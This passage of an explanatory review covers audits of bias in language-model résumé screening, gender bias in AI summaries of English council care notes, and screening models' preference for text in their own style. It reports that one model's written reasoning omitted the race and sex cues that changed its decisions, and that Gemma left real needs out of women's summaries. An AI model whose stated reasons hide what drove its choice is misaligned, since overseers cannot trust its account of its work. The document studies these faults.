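The best-known early audit found a strong preference for white names. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that software can measure how similar two texts are. They added 120 names to 554 public résumés and ranked the résumés by their similarity to 571 job descriptions in nine occupations. Résumés with white names ranked higher in 85.1% of cases, and those with women's names in 11.1%. In some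 comparisons, résumés with Black men's names ranked below those of other groups in every case.

A "case" here is a statistical test on a batch of top-ranked résumés, so the percentages measure how often a preference was detectable, not how large it was. People often misread them as the share of applicants who gained or lost.

Audits of chat models mostly found that women did better. An, Huang and colleagues had five models score about 361,000 fictitious résumés from 0 to 100 for *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2025). They assigned names and qualifications at random, which in a sample this large has the same effect as building pairs. All five models scored women higher, according to the team's VoxDev summary, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), and most scored Black men below white men.

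The detailed figures for GPT-3.5 come from the 2024 preprint, in which An and colleagues tested only that model. It scored Black women 0.38 points higher than white men, white women 0.22 higher and Black men 0.30 lower. If an employer hired everyone with a score of 80 or more, about 35% of candidates would qualify. Black women's chances would then be 1.7 percentage points better than those of similar white men, and Black men's 1.4 points worse. Scores for Black and white candidates overall differed by only 0.07 points, so a comparison by race alone would have missed most of these differences.

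In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (2026; preprint 2025), Rozado found a larger preference for women when models had to choose between two candidates. Each of 22 models received a job description and two CVs for the same profession, one under a man's name and one under a woman's, and then the same CVs with the names swapped. Across 70 professions and 30,690 usable decisions, the models chose the CV with the woman's name 56.9% of the time, and all 22 favored women overall. The impact ratio is 0.76 (43.1 / 56.9), below the four-fifths guideline.

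The audit by Gao and colleagues is the broadest test of recent models and includes four released in 2026. A positive number in the table means the model favoured men or white names. Figures in italics are not statistically significant after correcting for the number of models tested.

| Model | Released | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2023 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
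| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | *−0.35* | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2024 | *−0.16* | −0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | *−0.37* | *−0.03* |
| GPT-oss-120b | 2025 | *−0.16* | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2025 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2025 | *−0.40* | not reported |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2026 | −1.04 | −0.63 |
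| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | *−0.14* | *+0.11* |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2026 | −0.67 | *−0.18* |
| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

(The paper dates Claude Haiku 4.5 to 2024, but Anthropic released it in October 2025.)

Most of these gaps are small. Only Claude 3 Haiku's gender gap would fail the four-fifths guideline, with an impact ratio of about 0.79, because the model advanced just a quarter of candidates. Some results also look unstable. GPT-oss-120b advanced 13% of candidates in the race test and 45% in the gender test with the same instructions, which is a reason not to make much of differences of half a percentage point.

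Models still estimate higher salaries for men. Keita and colleagues made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés and asked five models, including GPT-4o-mini and versions of DeepSeek and Llama, to estimate a salary. Each model answered both as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for men, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

But the résumés differed in more than the name. For example, a man might be "decisive" and a woman "empathetic". In a smaller experiment on 300 résumés, the researchers tested the effect of this wording separately from that of the name, title and pronouns. Wording typical of men raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role. A man's name, title and pronouns raised it in only four, and in those four they accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap.

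### Why the audits disagree

Some of the conflicting results come from different kinds of system. The embedding models that Wilson and Caliskan tested were all versions of Mistral 7B, a text predictor, trained further to match related texts. Developers put chat models through post-training, partly to stop them from disparaging anyone. The web's preference for white names would therefore plausibly survive better in an embedding model.

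But the results there also depend on how names signal race. Some names are far more common in text than others, and models handle common words differently from rare ones. When Wilson and Caliskan changed how they matched Black and white names for frequency, the group that the models favoured in most cases could switch. Shortening the résumés, so that the name made up more of the text, increased the number of biased outcomes by 22.2%. So the 85.1% figure is weaker evidence about race than it first appears.

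To explain the change over time, Gao and colleagues suggest that early chat models reproduced the preferences in their pretraining data, later post-training overcorrected, and the newest post-training methods are bringing models back toward neutrality. An's team lists both overcompensation and the training data as likely causes. The post-training explanation fits the fact that models from several companies lean the same way, and that the only model to favour white names in Gao's audit also favoured men.

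This explanation has weak points. The only "before" model, GPT-3.5, had already been trained on human feedback. The return to neutrality is hard to see outside OpenAI's models, since GLM-5.1, the newest model on the list, has the second-largest gap in favour of Black names. None of these audits compared the same model before and after post-training. The closest evidence comes from Gadhia and colleagues, who found that post-training strengthened the pretrained OLMo 3 model's lean toward women.

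The two audits of GPT-3.5 are even harder to fit into a simple account, because An and colleagues found that it favoured women, while Gao and colleagues found that it favoured men. Audits of a single version can conflict too. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* cites two résumé audits of the June 2023 release of GPT-3.5, one that found extensive race and gender bias and one that found none.

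The most likely explanation is that the type of question affects the results as much as the choice of model does. An and colleagues asked for a score out of 100, while Gao and colleagues asked for a yes or no, and GPT-3.5 answered yes for 91% of candidates.

In Rozado's experiments, women's advantage became negligible when the models rated the same CVs one at a time, from 1 to 10, instead of choosing between two, and no single model showed a significant difference. A model forced to choose between two similar CVs has little to go on except the name, so a faint preference can decide the outcome. The order of the CVs mattered more than sex, and models picked the first candidate 63.5% of the time. Auditors who do not swap the order could easily mistake this for a preference between groups.

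In Rozado's data, models chose women more often in professions that employ more women, with a moderate correlation of 0.48. They favored women in every profession, though among carpenters the difference could have been due to chance. This looks like a stereotype from the training data on top of a general preference for women. Salary estimates may also reflect the training data, because a model asked what someone would earn can reproduce the existing pay gap even if it would recommend interviewing the woman.

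People also disagree about whether a preference for women or Black candidates is a fault. In a 2024 preprint, An and colleagues describe it as a potential way to reduce gender bias in hiring. Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, contrasts the view that everyone should get the same treatment with the view that fairness sometimes requires different treatment to even out results. Gao and colleagues reject a preference in either direction. US law on disparate treatment is closer to their position because it also protects men and white applicants.

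### Realistic prompts bring the gaps back

Earlier studies had found that a simple instruction not to discriminate could remove most of a model's bias. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether this holds when the prompt is more like one an employer would write. They used four anti-bias instructions, from a short reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fairness principles. With a bare prompt, the gaps in interview rates were close to zero.

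The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, and left the anti-bias instructions in place. With Meta's description, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer with only yes or no. Asking the commercial models to reason first removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Across the experiments, the gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

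The gaps stayed about the same size when Karvonen and Marks removed the language about diversity from Meta's careers page, which had seemed a likely cause. They don't know what causes the gaps. Their prompts also lacked the detailed job descriptions that a real employer would normally include, and adding them might change the results again.

The models' explanations did not help detect the bias. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet chose Black candidates and women for interviews 10 to 11 points more often. Changing the demographic signal changed the decision for 63 résumés, but the model's written reasoning did not mention race or sex for any of them.

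### Whether human reviewers correct the advice

Employers usually respond to such findings by saying that a person makes the final decision. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested that safeguard on 528 people recruited online. Each participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates for interview. Four candidates were equally qualified, two of them white and two either Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was plainly unsuitable. All five had men's names. A simulated AI recommended some of the candidates, and the researchers controlled its racial preference.

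Anyone who avoided the unsuitable candidate had to pick two people from one group and one from the other. The table gives the estimated share of shortlists with a white majority.

| AI advice | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Only white candidates | 90.4% | 84.8% |
| Mostly white candidates | 75.0% | 70.4% |
| One from each group | 48.8% | 53.7% |
| No advice | 49.3% | 41.4% |
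| Mostly non-white candidates | 25.0% | 22.7% |
| Only non-white candidates | 9.3% | 13.8% |

When the advice was moderately biased, at levels taken from tests of real embedding models, participants reproduced the bias almost exactly. They resisted a little when the bias was extreme. The advice also influenced participants who rated it as low quality. For high-status jobs, they were 44.6% less likely to favour white candidates when it recommended only non-white ones.

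The experiment probably exaggerates how readily a professional recruiter would follow the AI's advice. The qualified candidates were equally good, so following the advice did not mean choosing a worse one, and a sensible person in a hurry might use it to break the tie. Most participants were not experienced recruiters. The researchers also dropped the 15% of trials in which someone chose the unsuitable candidate, whom the AI never recommended, which may have removed some of the people least attentive to the advice. Still, real shortlists often contain several people of similar merit, and recruiters are often in a hurry.

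Some participants first took an implicit association test, a sorting task that measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. Their later choices followed racial stereotypes about 13% less. The individual comparisons behind this figure were not statistically significant, though the result is promising for a five-minute exercise.

### Steering a shortlist

An employer could exploit this variation by trying several setups and keeping the one that produced the shortlist it wanted. This is an inference from the experiments, and the audits document no employer that has done it. Rozado does warn in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* that institutions could use AI as cover for discrimination.

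An employer who wanted to discriminate would usually achieve little by changing the model. Among the 2026 models in Gao's audit, gender gaps ranged from 0.67 points in favour of women to 0.11 in favour of men, which would affect only a handful of people among 1,000 applicants of each sex. Changing the prompt could have a larger effect, since Karvonen and Marks found gaps of up to 15 points with some combinations of model, company description and anti-bias instruction. An employer who found such a combination would also have a prompt on file that explicitly forbade discrimination. In their tests the gap always favoured Black candidates and women, so this method would be more useful for excluding white men than Black women.

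If a model compares candidates two at a time and tends to choose the first, whoever arranges the list can help any group by putting its members first. Whoever sets the cut-off score can also influence who passes. GPT-3.5's scores in the 2024 preprint clustered at multiples of five, so a small change in the cut-off could remove many candidates at once.

An employer could also make a favoured candidate look better by adding a decoy, a candidate who is slightly worse in every respect. Valkanova (2024) tested models for this effect in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*. Keita and colleagues report that the effect appeared when a model was given the role of a recruiter, and that gender made it stronger.

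The wording of a job advertisement can matter too. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) had six models play job seekers and rate their interest in advertisements. When the wording was subtly exclusionary, Black personas gave the lowest ratings, about 6.8 out of 10, and ratings barely differed between women and men of the same race. The applicants were simulated and explicitly labeled by race, so the result is weak evidence of how real people would respond.

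Records of the setups the employer tried and rejected, with the shortlists each produced, would be better evidence of intent than the final prompt.

### What reduced the gaps

Hiding names is the simplest remedy. When Rozado replaced them with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" and gave each label equally often to men and women, the gender gap disappeared, as it had to, because the CVs contained no other sign of sex. This confirms that the names caused the gap, but real CVs contain more clues. In the later, broader experiment on 20 models, Rozado removed the line stating each person's sex but kept the names. The share of favourable decisions that went to women fell only from 56.4% to 54.1%.

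Karvonen and Marks showed that models can still show racial bias when names are hidden. When they added an alumni network to anonymous résumés, models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over those from Georgetown and Emory. Employers can't sensibly prevent this by removing education from every résumé.

Scoring candidates separately made the gender gap negligible in Rozado's tests, and it removes the advantage of being listed first. An employer who needs direct comparisons can run each pair in both orders and treat a changed answer as a tie. Both methods take little effort, but neither would have removed the gaps that Karvonen and Marks found, because the models they tested already judged candidates one at a time.

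Their own remedy edits the model's internal state while it runs. They first fed a model texts that differed only in race or sex and recorded the average internal activity for each group. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, *u*, along which the model represents that attribute. For any new input with internal state *v*, the software calculates how far *v* lies along *u*, written ⟨*v*, *u*⟩, and moves it to *m*, the midpoint between the two groups:

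*v*′ = *v* − (⟨*v*, *u*⟩ − *m*) *u*

The edit gives every candidate the same neutral value along that direction and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. The software repeats the edit at every layer and for every word or piece of a word.

The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in all four open models tested, and usually to below 1 point. It also shrank the gap between colleges, even though it was built from texts that stated race or implied it through names. Scores on a standard test of general knowledge fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small, 0.5 for Gemma 2 27B, and 1.1 and 3.7 for the two Gemma 3 models. The method requires access to the model's internals, so a company using a closed model would have to rely on the provider to apply it.

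## Summaries of care records in English councils

The models in the hiring audits scored people or chose between them, whereas English councils use language models to write up and summarise notes about people who may need care. A social worker still decides how much help each person gets, but may do so after reading the model's account of the case. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested whether that account depends on the person's gender.

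### Swapping the gender in real case notes

Sam Rickman, a researcher at the London School of Economics (LSE), started with the records of 3,046 older adults who received care from a London council between 2010 and 2020. The records included "pen portraits", in which social workers described a person's needs at the time of an assessment. Rickman kept portraits of 200 to 500 words. He excluded duplicates and portraits that would not make sense with the gender changed, such as those mentioning a mastectomy.

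Rickman used Llama 3, an open model that Meta released in 2024, to correct the spelling and punctuation of each portrait and then to write a second version with the gender swapped. Rickman discarded any pair whose sentences no longer matched in length. That left 617 pairs, 361 originally about women and 256 about men. The method is a paired test, like the résumé audits, but it uses real documents.

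Four models summarised both versions of each portrait: Llama 3 8B, Google's Gemma 7B, and two models from 2019, Meta's BART and Google's T5. Each model did this at six maximum lengths, which gives 617 × 2 × 4 × 6 = 29,616 summaries, or 14,808 pairs. (LSE's press statement, *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (2025), mistakenly gives 29,616 as the number of pairs.)

Rickman's standard was counterfactual fairness, which requires a model to treat a person as it would have if only their gender had been different. For a summary *S*, this means that for every possible text *s*:

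*P*(*S* = *s* | note about a woman) = *P*(*S* = *s* | same note about a man)

Nobody can check this directly, because the number of possible summaries is practically unlimited. Rickman instead compared the tone of the summaries, how often they mentioned certain themes, and how often they used each word.

### The size of the differences

Rickman measured tone with two automated classifiers that score sentences from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and dropped a third because it scored the original notes differently depending on gender. Gemma's summaries of women were more positive than its summaries of men, by 0.007 on one classifier and 0.042 on the other. Llama 3 showed no significant gap. A positive tone can make a person seem to need less help, so it is not necessarily an advantage.

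The two classifiers hardly agreed with each other (their correlation was 0.09), so the word counts are better evidence. This table gives the number of terms on each theme across all the summaries by the two newer models:

| Theme | Gemma: women | Gemma: men | Llama 3: women | Llama 3: men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
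| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |
| Subjective language | 22,143 | 22,153 | 14,958 | 14,767 |

Gemma's first three gaps are statistically significant, and none of Llama 3's are. Gemma used 5% more physical-health terms and 8% more mental-health terms for men than for women. Each model wrote 3,702 summaries for each gender, so the average Gemma summary contained about 4.1 physical-health terms for a man and 3.9 for a woman. Most individual summaries would therefore show little gender difference in the number of physical-health terms.

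Single words differed more. Rickman counted a word only if two separate statistical tests found a gap, and 34 words passed for Gemma, 21 for BART, two for T5 and none for Llama 3. Some of Gemma's were:

| Word | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| text | 5,042 | 2,726 |
| despite | 753 | 478 |
| able | 689 | 848 |
| unable | 276 | 373 |
| complex | 105 | 167 |
| disabled | 1 | 18 |

In one pair of summaries, Gemma described an 84-year-old man as having "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". Its summary of the same notes about a woman read, "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care."

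A single pair like this proves little. The models choose words partly at random, so Gemma might have produced two equally different summaries from the same note. Totals across all the summaries are better evidence, but counts of the rarest words should still be treated with caution. Each note had six summaries per gender, so the 18 uses of "disabled" for men could have come from only three notes.

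The table shows that Gemma also used "able" more often for men, which complicates the claim that it plays down what women cannot do. The most common difference was stylistic. Gemma tended to begin a woman's summary by describing the document ("The text describes…") and a man's by describing the man.

The change of style also removed detail. One man's summary mentioned a serious fall and a broken bone in the neck, while the woman's referred only to her situation and healthcare needs. Rickman also checked whether the models had invented conditions for men, but a search for 54 medical terms found only 18 invented ones in all 29,616 summaries, 11 of them for women. The difference therefore arose mostly because Gemma left real problems out of women's summaries.

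### Why Gemma and not Llama 3

Rickman does not identify a cause of the bias, and the experiment could not have found one, because it compared finished models whose makers have not published their training data. Both models were post-trained, so the bias could have come from pretraining or post-training. Running the same notes through the version of Gemma that Google released without post-training would help to show which.

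Gemma often opens a summary by describing the text, which uses up space in a short summary and could explain some of the missing detail. If that were the main reason, the gap should be widest in the shortest summaries. Rickman found no sign that the gender gap in tone depended on summary length, though that check pooled all four models.

The design may also have favoured Llama 3, because Llama 3 prepared the notes and Rickman kept only the pairs whose two versions matched in length. This may have selected notes that Llama 3 was especially likely to treat evenly. It probably does not explain the whole difference, because Rickman cites separate tests by Shan and colleagues in which Llama 3 was also fairer than Gemma. But Rickman also mentions work that found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised Wikipedia content, so Llama 3 may be less fair on other tasks than it was on care notes.

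### From a softer summary to less care

For the bias to reduce the care a woman receives, several things have to happen:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The model describes a woman's needs less fully than a man's | Measured for Gemma 7B, on short notes |
| A social worker relies on the summary instead of the full record | Plausible, because records can span decades, but not measured in this study |
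| The social worker judges the woman's needs to be lower | Not measured |
| The council gives her less care, or gives it later | Not measured |

The third step is the most uncertain. Participants in Wilson and colleagues' hiring experiment largely followed biased recommendations, but a summary only affects the reader's impression and doesn't recommend a choice. Social workers also meet the people they assess. Rickman expects this to correct some of the bias but thinks it optimistic to assume it would correct all of it. Researchers could test this step by giving social workers one summary from each pair and asking how many hours of care the person needs.

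The last step is more likely to follow if the third happens, because councils allocate care according to the need their staff perceive. Rickman makes this point in LSE's statement.

### Google's reply and the models councils use

Google said it would examine the findings, according to Technology Magazine's *Gender Biases in Google's AI Compromise Healthcare, LSE Says*. That article and Digital Watch's *AI tools risk gender bias in women's health care* also reported Google's point that Rickman had tested the first generation of Gemma, which was by then in its third. This is a fair point about Rickman's specific figures. Google has since released a fourth generation, and the Gemma 4 model showed no significant gender gap in Gao and colleagues' hiring audit, although choosing whom to interview is a very different task from summarising notes.

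However, newer or larger models are not necessarily fairer. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) examined how open models summarised people's accounts of their own lives, and found race and gender biases that larger models did not reliably fix. Some summaries emphasised work for Black women and leisure for white women. The paper suggests that larger models may add more bias when they rephrase a story.

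The bigger problem in applying Rickman's results is that nobody has published a list of the models that councils' tools use. LSE said in 2025 that more than half of English councils used language models to support social workers, but that it was unclear which models. Rickman ran open models directly, whereas councils usually buy a finished product. *Transcribing trust* (Parker, 2025) names Magic Notes, made by Beam, and Minute, which the UK government's AI unit built for councils. Rickman's study is good evidence that a summarising tool can have this bias, but it does not show that any council's tool has it.

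The task also differs, because Rickman's models condensed a short description that a social worker had already written, while many current tools record a conversation and draft the notes from it. If such a tool leaves something out and the social worker doesn't notice, there may be no fuller written account to consult.

### How councils use these tools now

Research by the Ada Lovelace Institute found that 85 local authorities were using AI transcription in social care, according to the charity CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Some councils have gone well beyond a pilot. *How Microsoft AI Can Save 225,000 Social Care Hours Annually* (Potter, 2026) describes Lancashire's use of Microsoft's tools across its social care service.

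*New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026), from the Department of Health and Social Care, reports that a pilot in Swindon cut the average time to write up an assessment from 4 hours to 1.5, and the assessment conversation from 90 minutes to 30. The department presents both as benefits, and a social worker who doesn't have to take notes may well need less time. But a conversation a third as long gives people fewer chances to mention a problem, and the figures don't measure whether the assessments remained as accurate.

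For a study of such questions published in February 2026, the Ada Lovelace Institute conducted 39 interviews with social workers and managers at 17 councils in England and Scotland, according to Government Transformation's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges caution over AI scribe use in social care*. Almost all the social workers reported benefits from the AI transcription tools. But Social Work Today reports that councils mostly judged the tools by efficiency, not by what happened to the people receiving support, and often left frontline staff responsible for catching errors. The institute called current approaches to ethics and evaluation "limited and light-touch", as quoted in Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people*. Interviews can show how councils test the tools but cannot measure how often the tools are biased.

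*Emerging AI issues and trends in adult social care* (Lacey, 2026), a briefing from the Social Care Institute for Excellence, raises similar concerns. It draws on talks with four suppliers and two sector organisations, and on a meeting that 54 people attended in August. Contributors worried that summaries could shape a social worker's judgement even when the social worker formally made the decision. They also found time savings much easier to demonstrate than fairness. Lacey stresses that this was not formal research, so the briefing is better evidence of what concerns people in the field than of how common the problems are.

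The public seem to accept AI note-taking tools if somebody checks the output. Meers, Leishman, Salter and colleagues (2026) studied attitudes to AI notes in care assessments in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*. Slides from the Administrative Fairness Lab at York Law School describe an experiment that randomly assigned 1,127 carers to one of three scenarios. Participants were fairly happy with an AI note-taker when a person reviewed its work, and strongly disliked having no review.

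Human reviewers would not easily catch the bias that Rickman found. A social worker can notice a wrong diagnosis or a fall that was left out, but each sentence in a summary that plays down a woman's needs may be true. The reviewer also never sees how the model would have described a man with the same needs.

### What the equality duty requires

A council can make that comparison before it buys a tool, and UK law gives it a reason to. The public sector equality duty, part of the Equality Act 2010, requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity, and foster good relations between groups. The Local Government Association's *Responsibly buying AI*, a guide written with the equality and data protection regulators, explains how the duty applies to councils in England.

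According to the guide, before deciding to buy a tool, a council must assess how it may affect people with different protected characteristics, such as sex and race. Decision-makers need to see that assessment, and the council has to keep monitoring the tool afterwards. The effort should be proportionate to the possible harm, but a lack of time or money is not an excuse. The council remains responsible even if it hires a contractor. The guide also recommends keeping written records and notes that a council may decide not to buy.

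The duty concerns how a council reaches its decision, so meeting it does not guarantee an unbiased tool. The Act separately prohibits discrimination, and the guide tells buyers to ask whether a tool could cause it directly or indirectly. Indirect discrimination is roughly the British equivalent of disparate impact. Data protection law requires a further assessment when using personal data is likely to put people at high risk. For an AI tool, the assessment should explain any errors or variation in performance that could make the tool unfair.

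The guide does not prescribe an experiment for summarising tools. A version of Rickman's experiment would be a sensible choice, since the code is public and councils already have suitable notes. A council would need to repeat it whenever the supplier changed the model, because buyers following the guide should reconsider equality risks after upgrades.

Central government's *Data and AI Ethics Framework* also tells public bodies to reduce model bias and comply with the equality duty. In November 2026, the government published *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care*, non-statutory national guidance aimed mainly at councils. Rickman wants regulators to go further and require bias measurement for models used in long-term care.

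### Why a council might not notice, or mind

The documented reason councils adopt AI tools to summarise care records is to save staff time and money. In November 2026, for example, Eichler reported in *Worcestershire council eyes AI as 22 social care roles face axe* that an AI tool could help replace the jobs the council was cutting. No council is known to have chosen a tool because it understates women's needs, and neither Rickman nor Lacey describes a council that did.

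Even so, an unnoticed bias could suit a council that is short of money. This is an inference, not a finding from any of these studies. If a tool exaggerated people's needs, the care budget would overrun and managers would look for the cause. A tool that understated needs would reduce spending, which the council might mistake for efficiency. A woman who received too little care would be unlikely to suspect the summary, because she would never see the summary a man would have received. Lacey's contributors feared that pressure to save money could lead councils to introduce tools before considering the ethical and legal problems. That would make such a bias even less likely to be noticed.

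A council might not gain from the bias. Rickman compared summaries of women with summaries of men, not with what a social worker would have written, so we can't tell from the study whether Gemma would lower total spending. Too little care now may also lead to a crisis that costs more later. But a council that tested its tool, found a gap between women and men, and kept using it would be much closer to deliberately exploiting the bias. Its equality assessment could then become important evidence, as officials' written records did in the US grant cancellations.

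## Job applicants who write in the screening model's own style

Many job applicants now write their résumés with the same kinds of model that employers use to screen them. If a screening model has self-preference, a bias toward its own text, applicants can gain an advantage by writing with that model. Unlike the biases in the hiring audits, this one doesn't depend on the applicant's race or sex.

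*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) reports the best-known test of whether screening models favor résumés written in their own style. It cites surveys in which nearly 45% of job seekers had used generative AI on their résumés and 51% of companies used AI in recruitment.

### Choosing between two summaries of one person

The researchers took 2,245 résumés that real job seekers had written on LiveCareer, a résumé-building site, before language models came into wide use. They changed only the executive summary, the short paragraph in which candidates describe themselves. Seven models, plus two much smaller ones for comparison, each read the rest of every résumé and wrote a new summary of 30 to 80 words. Each model then received its own summary and the human one, in random order and without the rest of the résumé, and had to choose "A" or "B".

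The simplest measure of self-preference is a difference between two selection rates:

bias = *P*(chosen | model's own text) − *P*(chosen | human text)

If a model judges 100 pairs and picks its own summary in 90 of them, its bias is 90% − 10% = 80%. This figure is easy to mistake for the share of pairs in which the model picked its own summary.

This measure would count a model as biased even if its summaries really were better written. Xu and colleagues therefore also used a regression to estimate how strongly each model would favour its own text if the two summaries were equally good. The regression gives a number, *β*, and the adjusted bias is:

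adjusted bias = *e*^*β* / (1 + *e*^*β*) − 1 / (1 + *e*^*β*)

For GPT-4o, *β* was 2.305, which gives odds of about ten to one (*e*^*β* ≈ 10) in favour of its own text. The adjusted bias was therefore 10/11 − 1/11, or about 82%.

| Evaluator | Raw bias | Adjusted bias | Adjusted bias when the model only reworded the human summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.6% | 81.9% | 48.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.3% | 78.9% | 68.7% |
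| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.9% | 78.0% | 46.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.5% | 71.6% | 63.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 93.6% | 67.9% | 54.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 93.0% | 66.9% | 63.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 57.0% | 28.0% | 25.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 26.1% | 11.6% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −3.2% | −1.4% | −5.9% |

*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* reports a headline range of 67% to 82%, which covers the six larger models in the middle column. An earlier draft gave 68% to 88%, and the extended abstract published in 2025 gave 68% to 92%, so the exact figures are unreliable.

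### Whether the quality control convinces

Both versions of a résumé described the same person, but their summaries contained different facts. In the original summary, one applicant asked for a customer service job and mentioned a talent for solving network problems. GPT-4-turbo's replacement added a university degree, fluency in English and Twi, and top customer satisfaction ratings, all taken from the rest of the résumé. An evaluator that saw only the two summaries had a good reason to prefer the one that listed more qualifications.

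The regression adjusts for length, tone, types of word, and how closely the summary matches the rest of the résumé. These are rough proxies for quality, and they can't distinguish a useful fact from filler. Adjusting for them may also remove some of the real bias, if a model rates its own text higher because of its tone and vocabulary.

The last column of the table shows a better test, in which Xu and colleagues told the models to reword the human summary without adding or removing anything. The adjusted bias of the six larger models fell to between 47% and 69%, which suggests that extra facts accounted for part of the original result. A large preference remained, though some of the rewording may have made the summaries clearer.

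The researchers also asked 18 people recruited online which summary was better. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B always chose their own summary, even where people preferred the human one. This is the paper's most direct evidence of bias, but according to the earlier draft, it is based on only 30 pairs.

The forced choice probably enlarges all of these numbers, as it did the gender gap in Rozado's experiments. Allowing ties may not prevent this. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) let models decline to choose between equally qualified candidates and found that the models often picked one anyway.

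### From a preference to a shortlist

To estimate the effect on hiring, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlists in 24 occupations, 30 times each. For each shortlist, they pooled two summaries for each of five people, one written by the person and one by the evaluating model. The evaluating model (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 or Llama 3.3 70B) then picked four of the ten. An unbiased model would pick two of each kind on average. Instead, applicants who used the evaluating model were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. The gap was widest in sales and accounting and narrowest in agriculture and car-related jobs.

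The wording may understate this result. The paper's chart plots the percentage for AI summaries minus the percentage for human ones. If the 60% is such a difference, AI summaries took at least 3.2 of the four places, four times as many as human summaries.

However, the evaluators saw only summaries, and a work history would normally give them much more information. The simulation also compared the evaluator's text only with human text, so it can't show whether an applicant needs the employer's own model or whether any good model would do.

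### The employer's model or any model

Xu and colleagues' other experiments suggest that the particular model matters much less. DeepSeek-V3 picked its own summary over GPT-4o's 64% of the time and over Llama 3.3 70B's 84%. GPT-4o preferred its own summaries to Llama's but picked DeepSeek's over its own 70% of the time. Llama was close to neutral. After the adjustment for quality, only DeepSeek still significantly favoured its own text over both rivals', by 12% and 15.5%. When the models only reworded human summaries, GPT-4o favoured both rivals' versions over its own.

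A larger comparison comes from *AI-AI Bias* (2024), a preprint by Laurito, Davis and colleagues that *PNAS* published in 2025. Five models wrote descriptions of products, scientific papers and films, and the same five chose between each AI description and a human one. Each of the five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges chose them only 36% of the time.

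Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, used the same data to separate a general liking for AI text from self-preference. With five writers and five judges there are 25 combinations, and in five of them a model judges its own text. The own-model premium is:

premium = average win rate in those 5 combinations − average win rate in the other 20

For products, the premium is 78.8% − 77.5% = 1.3 percentage points. Across all three datasets it was 1.9 points, which could easily be due to chance. The test would very probably have detected a premium of 5 points. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands and so has a business interest in the answer, but the paper discloses this and the data are public. All five models date from 2024 or earlier.

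Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, found slightly more self-preference in newer models. For each of ten jobs, eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates, and nine of the eleven scored the applications from 1 to 10. The evaluators broadly agreed on which models wrote the best letters. Gemini 3.5 Flash's letters scored 0.45 points above average when evaluators saw only the letter, but 0.12 above when they also saw the CV. With the CV included, the evaluators' preference for their own letters ranged from zero for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.22 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

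Differences this small can still decide who makes a shortlist. In the worst combination, the 25 stronger candidates all used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that runs on a laptop, and the 25 weaker ones all used DeepSeek V3.2. About two of the stronger candidates would have lost their places anyway through random variation in the scores, and another 1.8 lost theirs because of the choice of model. Real applicants don't divide so neatly, so the usual effect would be smaller.

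An applicant who wants to exploit the bias would therefore gain most from using any good model, and relatively little from finding out which one the employer uses.

### Recognition, familiarity and training data

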